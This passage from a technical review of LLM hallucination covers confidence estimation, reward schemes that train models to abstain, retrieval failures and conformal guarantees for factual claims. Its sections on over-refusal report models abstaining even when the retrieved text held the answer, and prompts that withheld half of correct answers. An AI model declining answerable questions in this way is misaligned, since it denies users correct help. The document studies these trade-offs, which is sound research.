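The 52% comes from a simulation, and real models can do better at a similar AUROC. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, checking whether two answers agreed removed about 68% of GPT-5's wrong answers and only about 14% of its right ones. The simulated model would have lost about 38% of its right answers to remove as many errors. A single AUROC does not determine how many right answers are lost at a particular threshold, so Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers against wrong ones. But a check that only reports agreement or disagreement has no stricter setting for removing the remaining errors.

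*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the confidence estimation method that best separated right answers from wrong ones was not the best calibrated.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Several studies from 2026 suggest that discrimination improves with scale. If it did so steadily, scaling alone would reduce the number of correct answers a model withholds when it abstains to avoid errors. *BAS* (2026) compares twelve models and finds that larger and more accurate ones tend to give more reliable confidence estimates, though several depart from the trend. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) scores the reasoning that models write before they answer, and its AUROC rises from 0.77 for a model with 4 billion parameters to 0.84 for one with 120 billion. Semantic entropy improved less steadily in the same comparison. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier found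 semantic entropy almost constant between 7 and 70 billion parameters, while P(True) seemed to improve with size.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a pilot, with 108 forced choices per model, in which the ranking did not consistently follow model size or recency. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but the small GPT-4.1-nano came second with 0.87, well ahead of the newer GPT-5-nano at 0.64. The ranking is only suggestive because the pilot had so few questions and no option to abstain.

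AI agents work through a task in many steps, and how well their stated confidence predicts success depends more on how far through the task they are than on the model's size. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured this using AUROC. Kimi K2.6, the largest model tested, scored 0.65 a fifth of the way through a task, 0.67 halfway and 0.82 at the end. The smallest, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 0.53 and 0.58 at the first two points. The models also differed in design and training, so size may not explain the gap between them. An agent that could recognise a failing task only at the end would already have done most of the work.

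Chakrabarti argues that larger models are in one sense less reliable, because their error rate rises by a larger percentage over a long answer. On one set of long factual answers, the estimated error rate of Qwen3-32B started at 11% and rose by 153%, to about 28%. The rate for Qwen3-0.6B started at 63% and rose by 14%, to about 72%. The larger model was still far more accurate at the end. But the finding matters for detection, because a greater share of a large model's errors come late in an answer, where semantic entropy works least well.

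Reasoning has mixed effects too. Yona and colleagues cite some studies in which reasoning models express their confidence better than other models, and others in which extended reasoning increases fabrication and makes models less willing to abstain. A better confidence signal does not help if the model still answers when its confidence is low.

Discrimination can improve with further training as well as with size. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), such training raised small models to an AUROC of about 0.75, including one that had started at 0.60.

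### What a detector can learn from examples

All of these detectors miss some errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector could ever be fully reliable, using an adaptation of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game of generating language from examples.

As before, an opponent picks the true language K from a countable list and reveals its members one at a time. This time the opponent also picks a set G, representing everything a language model could output. After each example, the detector may check whether finitely many strings belong to G, and must then say whether G contains anything outside K. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes, no matter which K, G and order the opponent picks.

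Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for a given list if and only if some program can identify the true language on that list from examples alone. Once a program has identified K, it can detect errors by checking more and more strings for one that is in G but not in K. Conversely, a program with a working detector can identify K by running the detector on each language on the list as if that language were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects every language that contains a string outside K, and the examples eventually rule out every language that lacks part of K. The first language on the list to pass both tests is K.

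Identification from examples is impossible for most infinite lists, so detection is too. In the number game, for example, if a model can output every whole number and 7 has not yet appeared, the detector cannot tell whether 7 is an error or a number the opponent is holding back.

The second version of the game removes the obstacle by including labelled falsehoods. The opponent presents every string in the domain with a correct label, "true" or "false". The detector reports an error when a string labelled "false" belongs to G. If the model can produce an error, such a string eventually appears, and if it cannot, the detector never raises a false alarm. This method works for every countable list.

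Both results concern perfect detection in the long run. The first does not prevent semantic entropy from catching most arbitrary errors, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 is imperfect. The second assumes that somebody eventually labels every falsehood, and it sets no limit on how long that takes. The game is also about whether a model can ever produce an error, whereas a user wants to know whether a particular answer is false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. The practical lesson is that examples of true text alone are a poor basis for a detector, and that examples of errors add information that more true text may never supply.

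### Answers that express doubt

With a threshold, a model either states an answer or withholds it. Yona and colleagues propose that the model instead give the answer in words that reflect its own confidence. The middle model in the ten-question example could state five answers plainly and mark the other five as doubtful. The user would then receive all seven right answers, and two of the three wrong ones would carry a warning.

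They call this faithful uncertainty and measure it by comparing confidence with decisiveness. Confidence is 1 minus the share of resampled answers that contradict the one given. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the answer from its wording alone. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two. In the birthday example, four of the ten samples gave 3 July, so the confidence in that date is 0.4. If "She was born on 3 July" sounds 95% certain, its faithfulness is 0.45. A reply that sounded 40% certain would score 1.

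This goal is attractive because it does not require the model to know the truth. The model only has to match its wording to its own probabilities, which are in principle available when it writes. Current models are far from doing so. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of the measure in which 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* provides evidence that models have a limited ability to report on their internal states. Researchers inserted the representation of a concept into a model's internal activity, and in some settings the model detected the insertion and named the concept. But detecting an artificial insertion is not the same as reporting uncertainty about a date. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn only to sound uncertain, for example by hedging whenever a rare name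 appears.

Fabrication is defined as a falsehood presented as fact, so a properly hedged error is not a fabrication. The distinction matters because hedging lets readers decide how much risk to accept, and no fixed threshold suits every purpose.

But a hedge is only as informative as the confidence behind it. A reply that made 3 July sound 40% likely would be faithful, although the true chance for a stranger's birthday is 1 in 365. "I don't know" would serve the user better. A model that named Murakami in all ten samples would be faithful if it gave his name without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them. Faithful wording therefore reduces the harm from poor discrimination but does not improve the discrimination itself.

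The commercial objection to abstention, that people prefer decisive answers, also applies to hedging. Yona and colleagues reply that a model could hedge selectively, for example by marking a single date or line of code as doubtful. They also consider post-training an obstacle, because it tends to make models overconfident, which weakens the signal that a faithful model would have to report.

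## How far training can lower the rate, and what it costs

Training can teach a model to act on whatever signal it has about its own knowledge, and finished models differ widely in how often they guess. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience, which the company now runs on major new releases. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

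Comparing these models fairly also requires their coverage, or how many questions each one answered. Coverage here leaves out partly correct answers. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Several figures are calculated from the published rate and the net score (right answers minus wrong ones). For example, a net score of 48 and a rate of 50% mean that Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's figures are ranges because they are inferred from its rank, second in accuracy after Fable 5.2.

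| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 91% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 12–21% | 86–91% | 14–24% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Argon answers half of a difficult set of questions, and about 4% of its answers are wrong. Opus 5.5 could not match that error rate by withholding answers at random, because about 20% of the answers it still gave would be wrong.

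Which model is best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer cancels one right answer, Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 13 points. If it cancels three, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon score within about three points of one another. If it cancels nine, only the two Gemini models score above zero. A low hallucination rate is not impressive in itself. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate of any model, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

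### What the differences reveal about training

Scores from different versions of the test are hard to compare. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised those that were ambiguous or erroneous, and added new ones. Argon's rate was 15% on the old version (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and 4% on the new one, while the rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, only fell from 51% to 50%. This may be because faulty questions cause some correct answers to be marked wrong, which matters most for a model that makes few real errors.

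Carbon's two published rates, 11% and 4%, both come from the new version, the first at high reasoning effort and the second at medium. The same model can therefore guess more or less often depending on how it is run.

Comparisons between successive models suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing without reducing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis measured accuracy of 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. On those figures, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by roughly 16 percentage points, while the share answered correctly fell by 1 point.

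A new release can differ from the old one in many ways, so these comparisons do not show which change in training helped. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, and most of them vary the reward a model receives in reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding abstention

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same question and a grader scores each one. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, this procedure favours guessing for the same reason that most benchmarks do.

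The simplest remedy is a three-way reward. TruthRL, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This builds a fixed confidence target of 50% into the model, which may be acceptable for trivia but is too low for questions about medication.

Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. This gives developers a choice, but they must train and maintain several models.

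### Rewarding accurate confidence

Mehul Damani and colleagues avoid choosing a penalty in Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer along with its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (c − y)²

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalises the gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. For example, a model might have a 60% chance of being right.

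| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.998 | −0.903 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.840 | −0.360 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.510 | −0.090 | 0.27 |

Overstating and understating confidence both cost the model something, so its best policy is to report 60%. The same holds for any other probability.

RLCR never rewards a model for abstaining. A model asked for a stranger's birthday scores best by naming a date and giving a confidence of 0.3%. Someone must then decide how to use that number, for instance by hiding every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. He et al. prove that the RLCR reward is twice the model's average score over all possible thresholds, so RLCR trains a model for every threshold but leaves the choice of threshold to an outside rule.

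### Rewarding claims that match the evidence

A single confidence score is of little use for an answer that contains several claims. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, train models that answer questions about images to give a confidence for each object, number or position they mention. During training, a program compares these claims with labels on the image or other evidence. The reward includes the term

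R = −average of (c − v)²

where c is the confidence in a claim and v is 1 if the evidence supports it and 0 if not. Suppose a model reports a red bus with confidence 0.9 and two cyclists with confidence 0.8, but the labels show one cyclist. The term is −(0.1² + 0.8²)/2, or about −0.33, and nearly all of the penalty comes from the cyclists.

SAVOR also rewards abstention, but only on questions where most of the model's sampled responses are wrong. The model loses reward if it abstains on a question it can usually answer. The grader compares the responses with a known answer, so it can catch even errors that the model repeats every time.

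On difficult yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.085, compared with 0.272 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues report that scores on two broader tests of general ability stayed essentially the same. A developer could build a similar reward for text by checking each claim against retrieved documents, but the reward would be only as reliable as the documents and the program that compares them with the answer.

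### Training a model to follow a stated target

Training one model to follow the confidence targets proposed by Kalai and colleagues has been difficult. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trained a model using their scoring rule and randomly chosen targets, but the model guessed about equally often whatever the target was. Its developers attributed this to noise from training on so many targets at once.

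He and colleagues found a more specific cause in how the training algorithm compares responses. The usual algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight responses to one question, six abstentions and two wrong answers. The table shows how strongly the algorithm discourages the wrong answers and encourages the abstentions.

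| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | Usual algorithm: wrong / abstain | Without the division: wrong / abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −1.73 / +0.58 | −0.75 / +0.25 |
| 90% | −9 | −1.73 / +0.58 | −6.75 / +2.25 |

The division cancels the size of the penalty, so the model receives the same training signal at both targets unless a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups preserve some of the difference, but they are rare and become rarer as training continues.

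Removing the division creates another problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, and a few questions with high targets can overwhelm the rest. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a target p by (1 − p)ᵇ. This shrinks gains and losses equally, so it doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile. With p = 0.9 and b = 1, for example, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The model learned to distinguish the targets when b stayed at 0, but its behaviour fluctuated sharply. It failed to distinguish them when b stayed at 1. Their method, RLEC, starts b at 0 and gradually raises it to 1.

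They trained two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems and factual questions, the latter from HotpotQA, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 26% to 10% of all questions, while correct answers fell from about 55% to 41%. The model thus lost a quarter of its correct answers in removing about three fifths of its wrong ones. Models trained with TruthRL or Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly responded to the target.

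Control was finest on competition mathematics, where He and colleagues varied the target in steps of one percentage point. At low targets, the model dropped many wrong answers and almost no right ones. It also behaved sensibly at targets up to 95%, although it was trained only on targets up to 90%.

### Facts outside the training subjects

RLEC worked much less well on factual questions from other sources. The next table compares it with RLCR and ordinary reinforcement learning in the larger model. The shortfall is how many percentage points the accuracy of the model's answers missed the target by, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%. The score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the target, and a model that always abstains gets zero.

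| Test | Training | Right when made to answer | Average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ordinary | 68.9% | 3.8 | 0.222 |
| | RLCR | 66.2% | 3.8 | 0.218 |
| | RLEC | 66.6% | 0.9 | 0.258 |
| AA-Omniscience | ordinary | 18.2% | 26.5 | −0.198 |
| | RLCR | 19.1% | 27.0 | −0.173 |
| | RLEC | 20.0% | 20.9 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | ordinary | 9.4% | 37.2 | −0.309 |
| | RLCR | 8.9% | 36.7 | −0.311 |
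| | RLEC | 8.3% | 36.8 | −0.132 |

On new questions from HotpotQA, which supplied half of the training examples, RLEC almost met the targets. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, it missed them by nearly 37 points on average. A model that got 8.3% of its answers right whatever the target would miss by 37.5 points. RLEC's abstentions on this test therefore hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Its score improved mainly because it answered fewer questions.

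On AA-Omniscience the abstentions were better placed, but the model still scored slightly below one that never answers. He and colleagues point out that errors on tests such as SimpleQA often reflect missing knowledge, so the model has few right answers to preserve. The narrow training data may also have contributed to the poor result. Either way, training the model to follow a target on familiar subjects did not guarantee that it would meet the target elsewhere. The larger and better-informed Gemini models show that a low error rate on AA-Omniscience is possible, but the RLEC experiment does not establish whether its method would produce one in such models.

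The three methods also differ in how finely they can be adjusted. RLCR's confidence scores were all multiples of 10%, so a threshold of 72% had the same effect as one of 78%. In the smaller model, RLEC came closer to the targets than RLCR but scored lower overall, 0.214 against 0.235, because it declined more questions it could have answered correctly.

### Changing only the prompt

Developers can also try to make a model more cautious without training it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its confidence and tell it that it will get a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also add five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1. This is greater than 0.4 when p is above 0.7, so the model should answer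 only if it is more than 70% confident.

To find out whether an abstention was justified, they then made the model give its best guess. A wrong guess meant that abstaining had prevented an error, while a right one meant that the model had withheld a correct answer, which is called over-refusal. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure people and things. The shares of all questions are calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

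| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 45% | 52% | 3% | 53% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23% | 6% | 71% | 22% |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 38% | 18% | 44% | 32% |

I-CALM intercepted 64% of the model's errors and withheld 19% of its right answers. The simple instruction intercepted 88% of the errors but withheld 53% of the right answers. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions while Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%, so a developer who tested it on one model would have learned little about its effect on the others.

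Announcing a reward for abstaining had the largest effect of the I-CALM prompt's three components, and asking for a confidence score kept the models from refusing indiscriminately. But for GPT-5 mini, discarding answers with low stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt when the share of questions answered was the same. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM was 28.7% better than the strongest alternative at separating errors from correct answers.

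Prompting takes far fewer resources than training and doesn't change the model's other abilities. But it can use only the judgement the model already has, and more than a third of the answers GPT-5 mini still gave were wrong. The I-CALM and RLEC experiments used different models and mostly different questions, so they don't show which approach is better.

### Teaching new facts

Developers could instead try to remove fabrications by teaching a model the facts it lacks. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues studied the risks of this approach in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by training a model on questions and answers and varying how many of the answers it already knew. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned the unfamiliar ones, it became more likely to answer other questions incorrectly.

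One interpretation is that examples of this kind train a model to state things its existing knowledge does not support. Stopping the training early reduced the harm, because the model had learned most of the familiar examples but few of the unfamiliar ones. The reinforcement learning methods above train the model on answers it has generated itself, so it does not have to reproduce facts it never learned, such as a stranger's birthday. For the same reason, those methods are a poor way to teach it such facts.

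### Other costs and limits

Training for abstention did not noticeably damage general ability in these experiments. When He and colleagues turned abstention off, the smaller RLEC model answered 57.4% of all test questions correctly, compared with 58.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The larger model scored 64.1%, compared with 64.0%. These tests cover mathematics, science and factual questions, so they would not detect a decline in writing or conversation.

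Long answers are harder to reward. Suppose a biography contains 30 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A grader that gives one verdict on the whole text would usually mark it wrong. With a penalty of 1, the model would learn to stop writing biographies, even though 95% of its claims were true. Scoring each claim separately, as SAVOR does for images, avoids this problem but requires evidence about every claim.

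All of these methods also depend on reliable grading. Suppose the target is 90% and the grader rejects 5% of right answers, perhaps because they use an unexpected spelling. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above about 94.7%, so training makes it too cautious. A lenient grader teaches the model to guess more often than its users want. If the grader accepts a fifth of wrong answers and the target is 50%, answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 37.5%.

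## What retrieval, checking and statistical guarantees can bound

Training can teach a model not to guess a stranger's birthday, but the date itself has to come from a source that contains it. Developers therefore connect models to search engines and databases, or add programs that check a draft before the user sees it. Most of these designs only lower the average fabrication rate measured in tests. A few put a bound on fabrication that holds, under stated assumptions, even for untested questions.

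### Looking the fact up

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. With live search, the model writes its own queries and opens web pages. This works very well on short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the ceiling for a test in which about 3% of the reference answers are wrong.

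Fan and colleagues built a harder test from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim, and another model asks it two follow-up questions in each conversation. In the first three subjects, a judging program takes up to five claims from each reply, fetches the full text of their sources, and counts a claim as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support it. In programming, a whole reply fails if it contains an invented package, import or function. The table gives the failure rates without and with web search.

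| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% → 33% | 84% → 30% | 86% → 29% | 26% → 29% | 60% → 30% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% → 36% | 75% → 53% | 74% → 49% | 32% → 16% | 54% → 38% |

Claude Opus 4.5's 30% failure rate was the lowest average of any setup, although search slightly raised its failure rate in programming. A true claim also fails if the cited source does not support it, so the 30% is not the share of claims that were false. The rate also depends on an imperfect judge, which agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

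Search prevents most invented sources, but models still often cite sources that do not support their claims. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a wrong or non-existent reference from 39% to 7%. The share not supported by the cited source fell from 84% to 30% for Opus, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents were fabricated.

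### How a search can fail

When a search finds nothing useful, the result depends on the model's instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model instructed to answer only from the passages it received. Given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained all 147 times. This prevented fabrication, but the instruction also kept the model from using what it had learned in training. With ordinary retrieved passages, it scored about six percentage points lower than with no passages, and it could no longer name the team Colin Kaepernick played for. The comparison is approximate because the model needed a different instruction when it had no passages. Restricting the model to the passages also made it vulnerable to tampering, since a corrupted passage was the only evidence it could use.

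Other models find the right page but don't use it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often answer from search-result snippets without opening the pages, and that these answers are more likely to be out of date and to carry citations that don't support them. Putting the relevant evidence directly in the prompt reduced but did not eliminate the failures. The retrieved answer sometimes scored higher than the model's outdated answer at first in the network's upper layers, but lower in the final ones. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) likewise traces errors to shallow processing of available evidence.

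A model can also be too cautious. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) checks each penalised response to see whether the retrieved text contained the answer. In pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were abstentions even though the text contained the answer.

To see how these failures combine, suppose a search misses the right page for 10% of questions, the model guesses wrongly on 60% of those, and it misreads the page for 5% of the rest. It gives a false answer to 6% + 4.5% = 10.5% of all questions. If it always abstained when the search failed, only the 4.5% would remain. But all three rates depend on the questions and the documents, and nothing in the design keeps any of them below a fixed level.

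### Training abstention on retrieved passages

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, trained two small models to decide when retrieved evidence is good enough. Each question came with five Wikipedia passages, and the model wrote a group of responses. If c is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, the reward is

- 1 − (1 − c)²/2 for a right answer
- −1 − c²/2 for a wrong answer.

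A wrong answer therefore loses 1.41 points at 90% confidence and 1.05 points at 30%. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other responses to the same question. Abstaining earns about 0.39 points if one of them was right and four were wrong, and loses about 0.39 if four were right and one was wrong.

The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The shares are calculated from the published scores. "Binary reward" gives credit only for right answers, and TruthRL is the three-way reward.

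| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% | 57.1% |
| Binary reward | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% | 50.5% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% | 36.5% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% | 31.4% |

CalibraRL gave two thirds fewer wrong answers than the prompted model and almost as many right ones. Compared with TruthRL, it lost about one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5 7B, however, it gave more right answers than TruthRL (26% against 24%) and fewer wrong ones (19% against 23%).

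Nearly a third of the answers to Natural Questions were still wrong, even with five passages to read. Abstention also transferred unevenly across datasets. A Llama model trained on TriviaQA gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA. As with abstention training without retrieval, a good average on familiar questions does not guarantee a good average on unfamiliar ones.

### Keeping facts outside the model

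Ordinary retrieval leaves a model's own memory in place, so the retrieved text can conflict with it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, instead stored specific facts outside the model from the start of training. An annotating program marked facts in Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and copied them into a database of 54.6 million entries. The cross-entropy loss excluded the tokens of those facts, so training did not reward the model for memorising them. The model learned to write a query where a fact belonged, and software inserted the value from the database.

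This method raised the factual precision of biographies written by a 382-million-parameter model from 14.0% to 31.9%. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0%.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dropped the written query and used the model's internal state to search the store directly. It also stored free-form pieces of text, about 240 million of them from Wikipedia. The table gives the scores of models with 360 million parameters.

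| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Same model, store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| PopQA | 16.2% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| TriviaQA | 7.5% | 31.4% | 6.0% |
| Precision in biographies | 10.0% | 34.2% | 18.7% |

The scores fell sharply without the store, so most of the specific knowledge was outside the model. With the store, this tiny model scored higher on SimpleQA Verified than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard.

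*KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 360 million parameters could hold about 720 million bits, or three bits for each of the 240 million entries in the external store. The store avoids this limit because it can grow without a larger model, but it needs its own memory. When Feldman and colleagues enlarged the store to 2.2 billion entries, they had to compress its search keys by a further factor of 2.5 to fit everything in memory.

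The store does not bound the rate of fabrication. Most of the larger system's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, some from failing to search, and few from misusing a correct entry. The software inserts the closest match, so if the store lacks a woman's birthday, the model may receive someone else's. Zhao and colleagues' earlier system rejects matches below a similarity of 0.6, but a fixed cut-off does not determine how often the accepted matches are wrong. Biographies remained mostly unsupported even with the store.

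### Measuring whether an answer fits the evidence

A separate program can compare a finished answer with the retrieved text. In *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Bhatt (2026) borrowed one such measure, called "uptake", from theories of prediction error in the brain. It measures how much a passage changed the probability of the answer. If a passage gives a woman's birthday as 12 March, the probability of that date might rise from 1/365 to 0.9. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 5.8, a high uptake. If the model instead answers 3 July, and the passage did not change the probability of that date, the uptake is zero, which suggests that the answer has no basis in the passage.

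Bhatt combined uptake with tests of whether a claim survives rewording. On 200 examples, half of them fabricated, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.80 without training, and a trained classifier with extra signals reached 0.87. Another proposed signal, comparing several of the model's explanations of why a claim was true, did not help because the model could justify falsehoods as coherently as truths.

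At its best threshold, the untrained detector caught 75% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 18% of the sound answers. If a system withholds the flagged answers, the error rate users see still depends on how often the system fabricates. If 10% of its answers were fabricated, 25 fabrications and 738 sound answers would remain out of every 1,000, an error rate of 3.3%. If half were fabricated, as in the test, the same detector would leave an error rate of 23%.

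Uptake can also mislead. If a model can already name Paris as the capital of France, a passage stating this adds little, so a correct answer can look ungrounded. And a false passage can make a false answer look well supported.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that blocks poorly supported answers. It calculates

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the share of three sampled answers that agree, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S exceeds 0.55. Hintsanen tried it on 50 hand-written questions and three older OpenAI models, counting a hallucination whenever a model answered but should have abstained.

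| Model | No safeguard | Gate only | Instruction to abstain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 24% | 6% | 4% |

The gate failed mainly on questions where two supplied sources disagreed, missing 70% of the errors of both GPT-4o models because the models chose one source and kept using it. An answer with the lowest values reported for these cases (A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26) scores 0.54, which is just enough to pass.

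For the GPT-4o models, adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing in this test. The gate was more useful for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which follows instructions less well. On 100 other questions with no supporting text, the instruction made that model abstain 62 times and the gate blocked every answer. The combined system takes about 22 model calls per question. With the GPT-4o models, it declined one of the ten questions it should have answered. Hintsanen presents the results as a proof of concept.

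### Deleting claims until the rest are probably true

The threshold of 0.55 has no special justification. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose a threshold that comes with a proof. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any confidence score into a guarantee by testing it on labelled examples. The procedure has four steps:

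1. Collect n questions like those the system will face. Have the model answer them, split each answer into separate claims and give every claim a confidence score.
2. Have people label each claim true or false, and record the highest score of any false claim in each answer. If an answer has no false claims, record zero.
3. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. For a target error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
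4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose the target is 10% and nine labelled questions have highest false scores of 0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.64 and 0.78. The threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.9 = 9, which is 0.78. The system then uses it to filter a new answer about a stranger.

| Claim | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| She is a chemist | 0.95 | keep |
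| She works in Leeds | 0.83 | keep |
| She won a national prize | 0.70 | delete |
| She was born on 3 July | 0.30 | delete |

The proof uses the new answer's highest false score, which is unknown, as a tenth score alongside the other nine. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, each of the ten scores is equally likely to be the largest, ignoring ties. A false claim in the new answer survives only if that answer's score is the largest, which happens one time in ten. This assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the questions would not change the probabilities.

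The proof doesn't require the model to be calibrated or the scores to be good. Poor scores only cause the system to delete more true claims. If some falsehoods score as high as remembered facts, as Guo and Li's memory theorem predicts, a strict target may force the system to delete every claim. The target also determines the minimum number of labelled questions, which is nine for an error rate of 10% and 99 for 1%.

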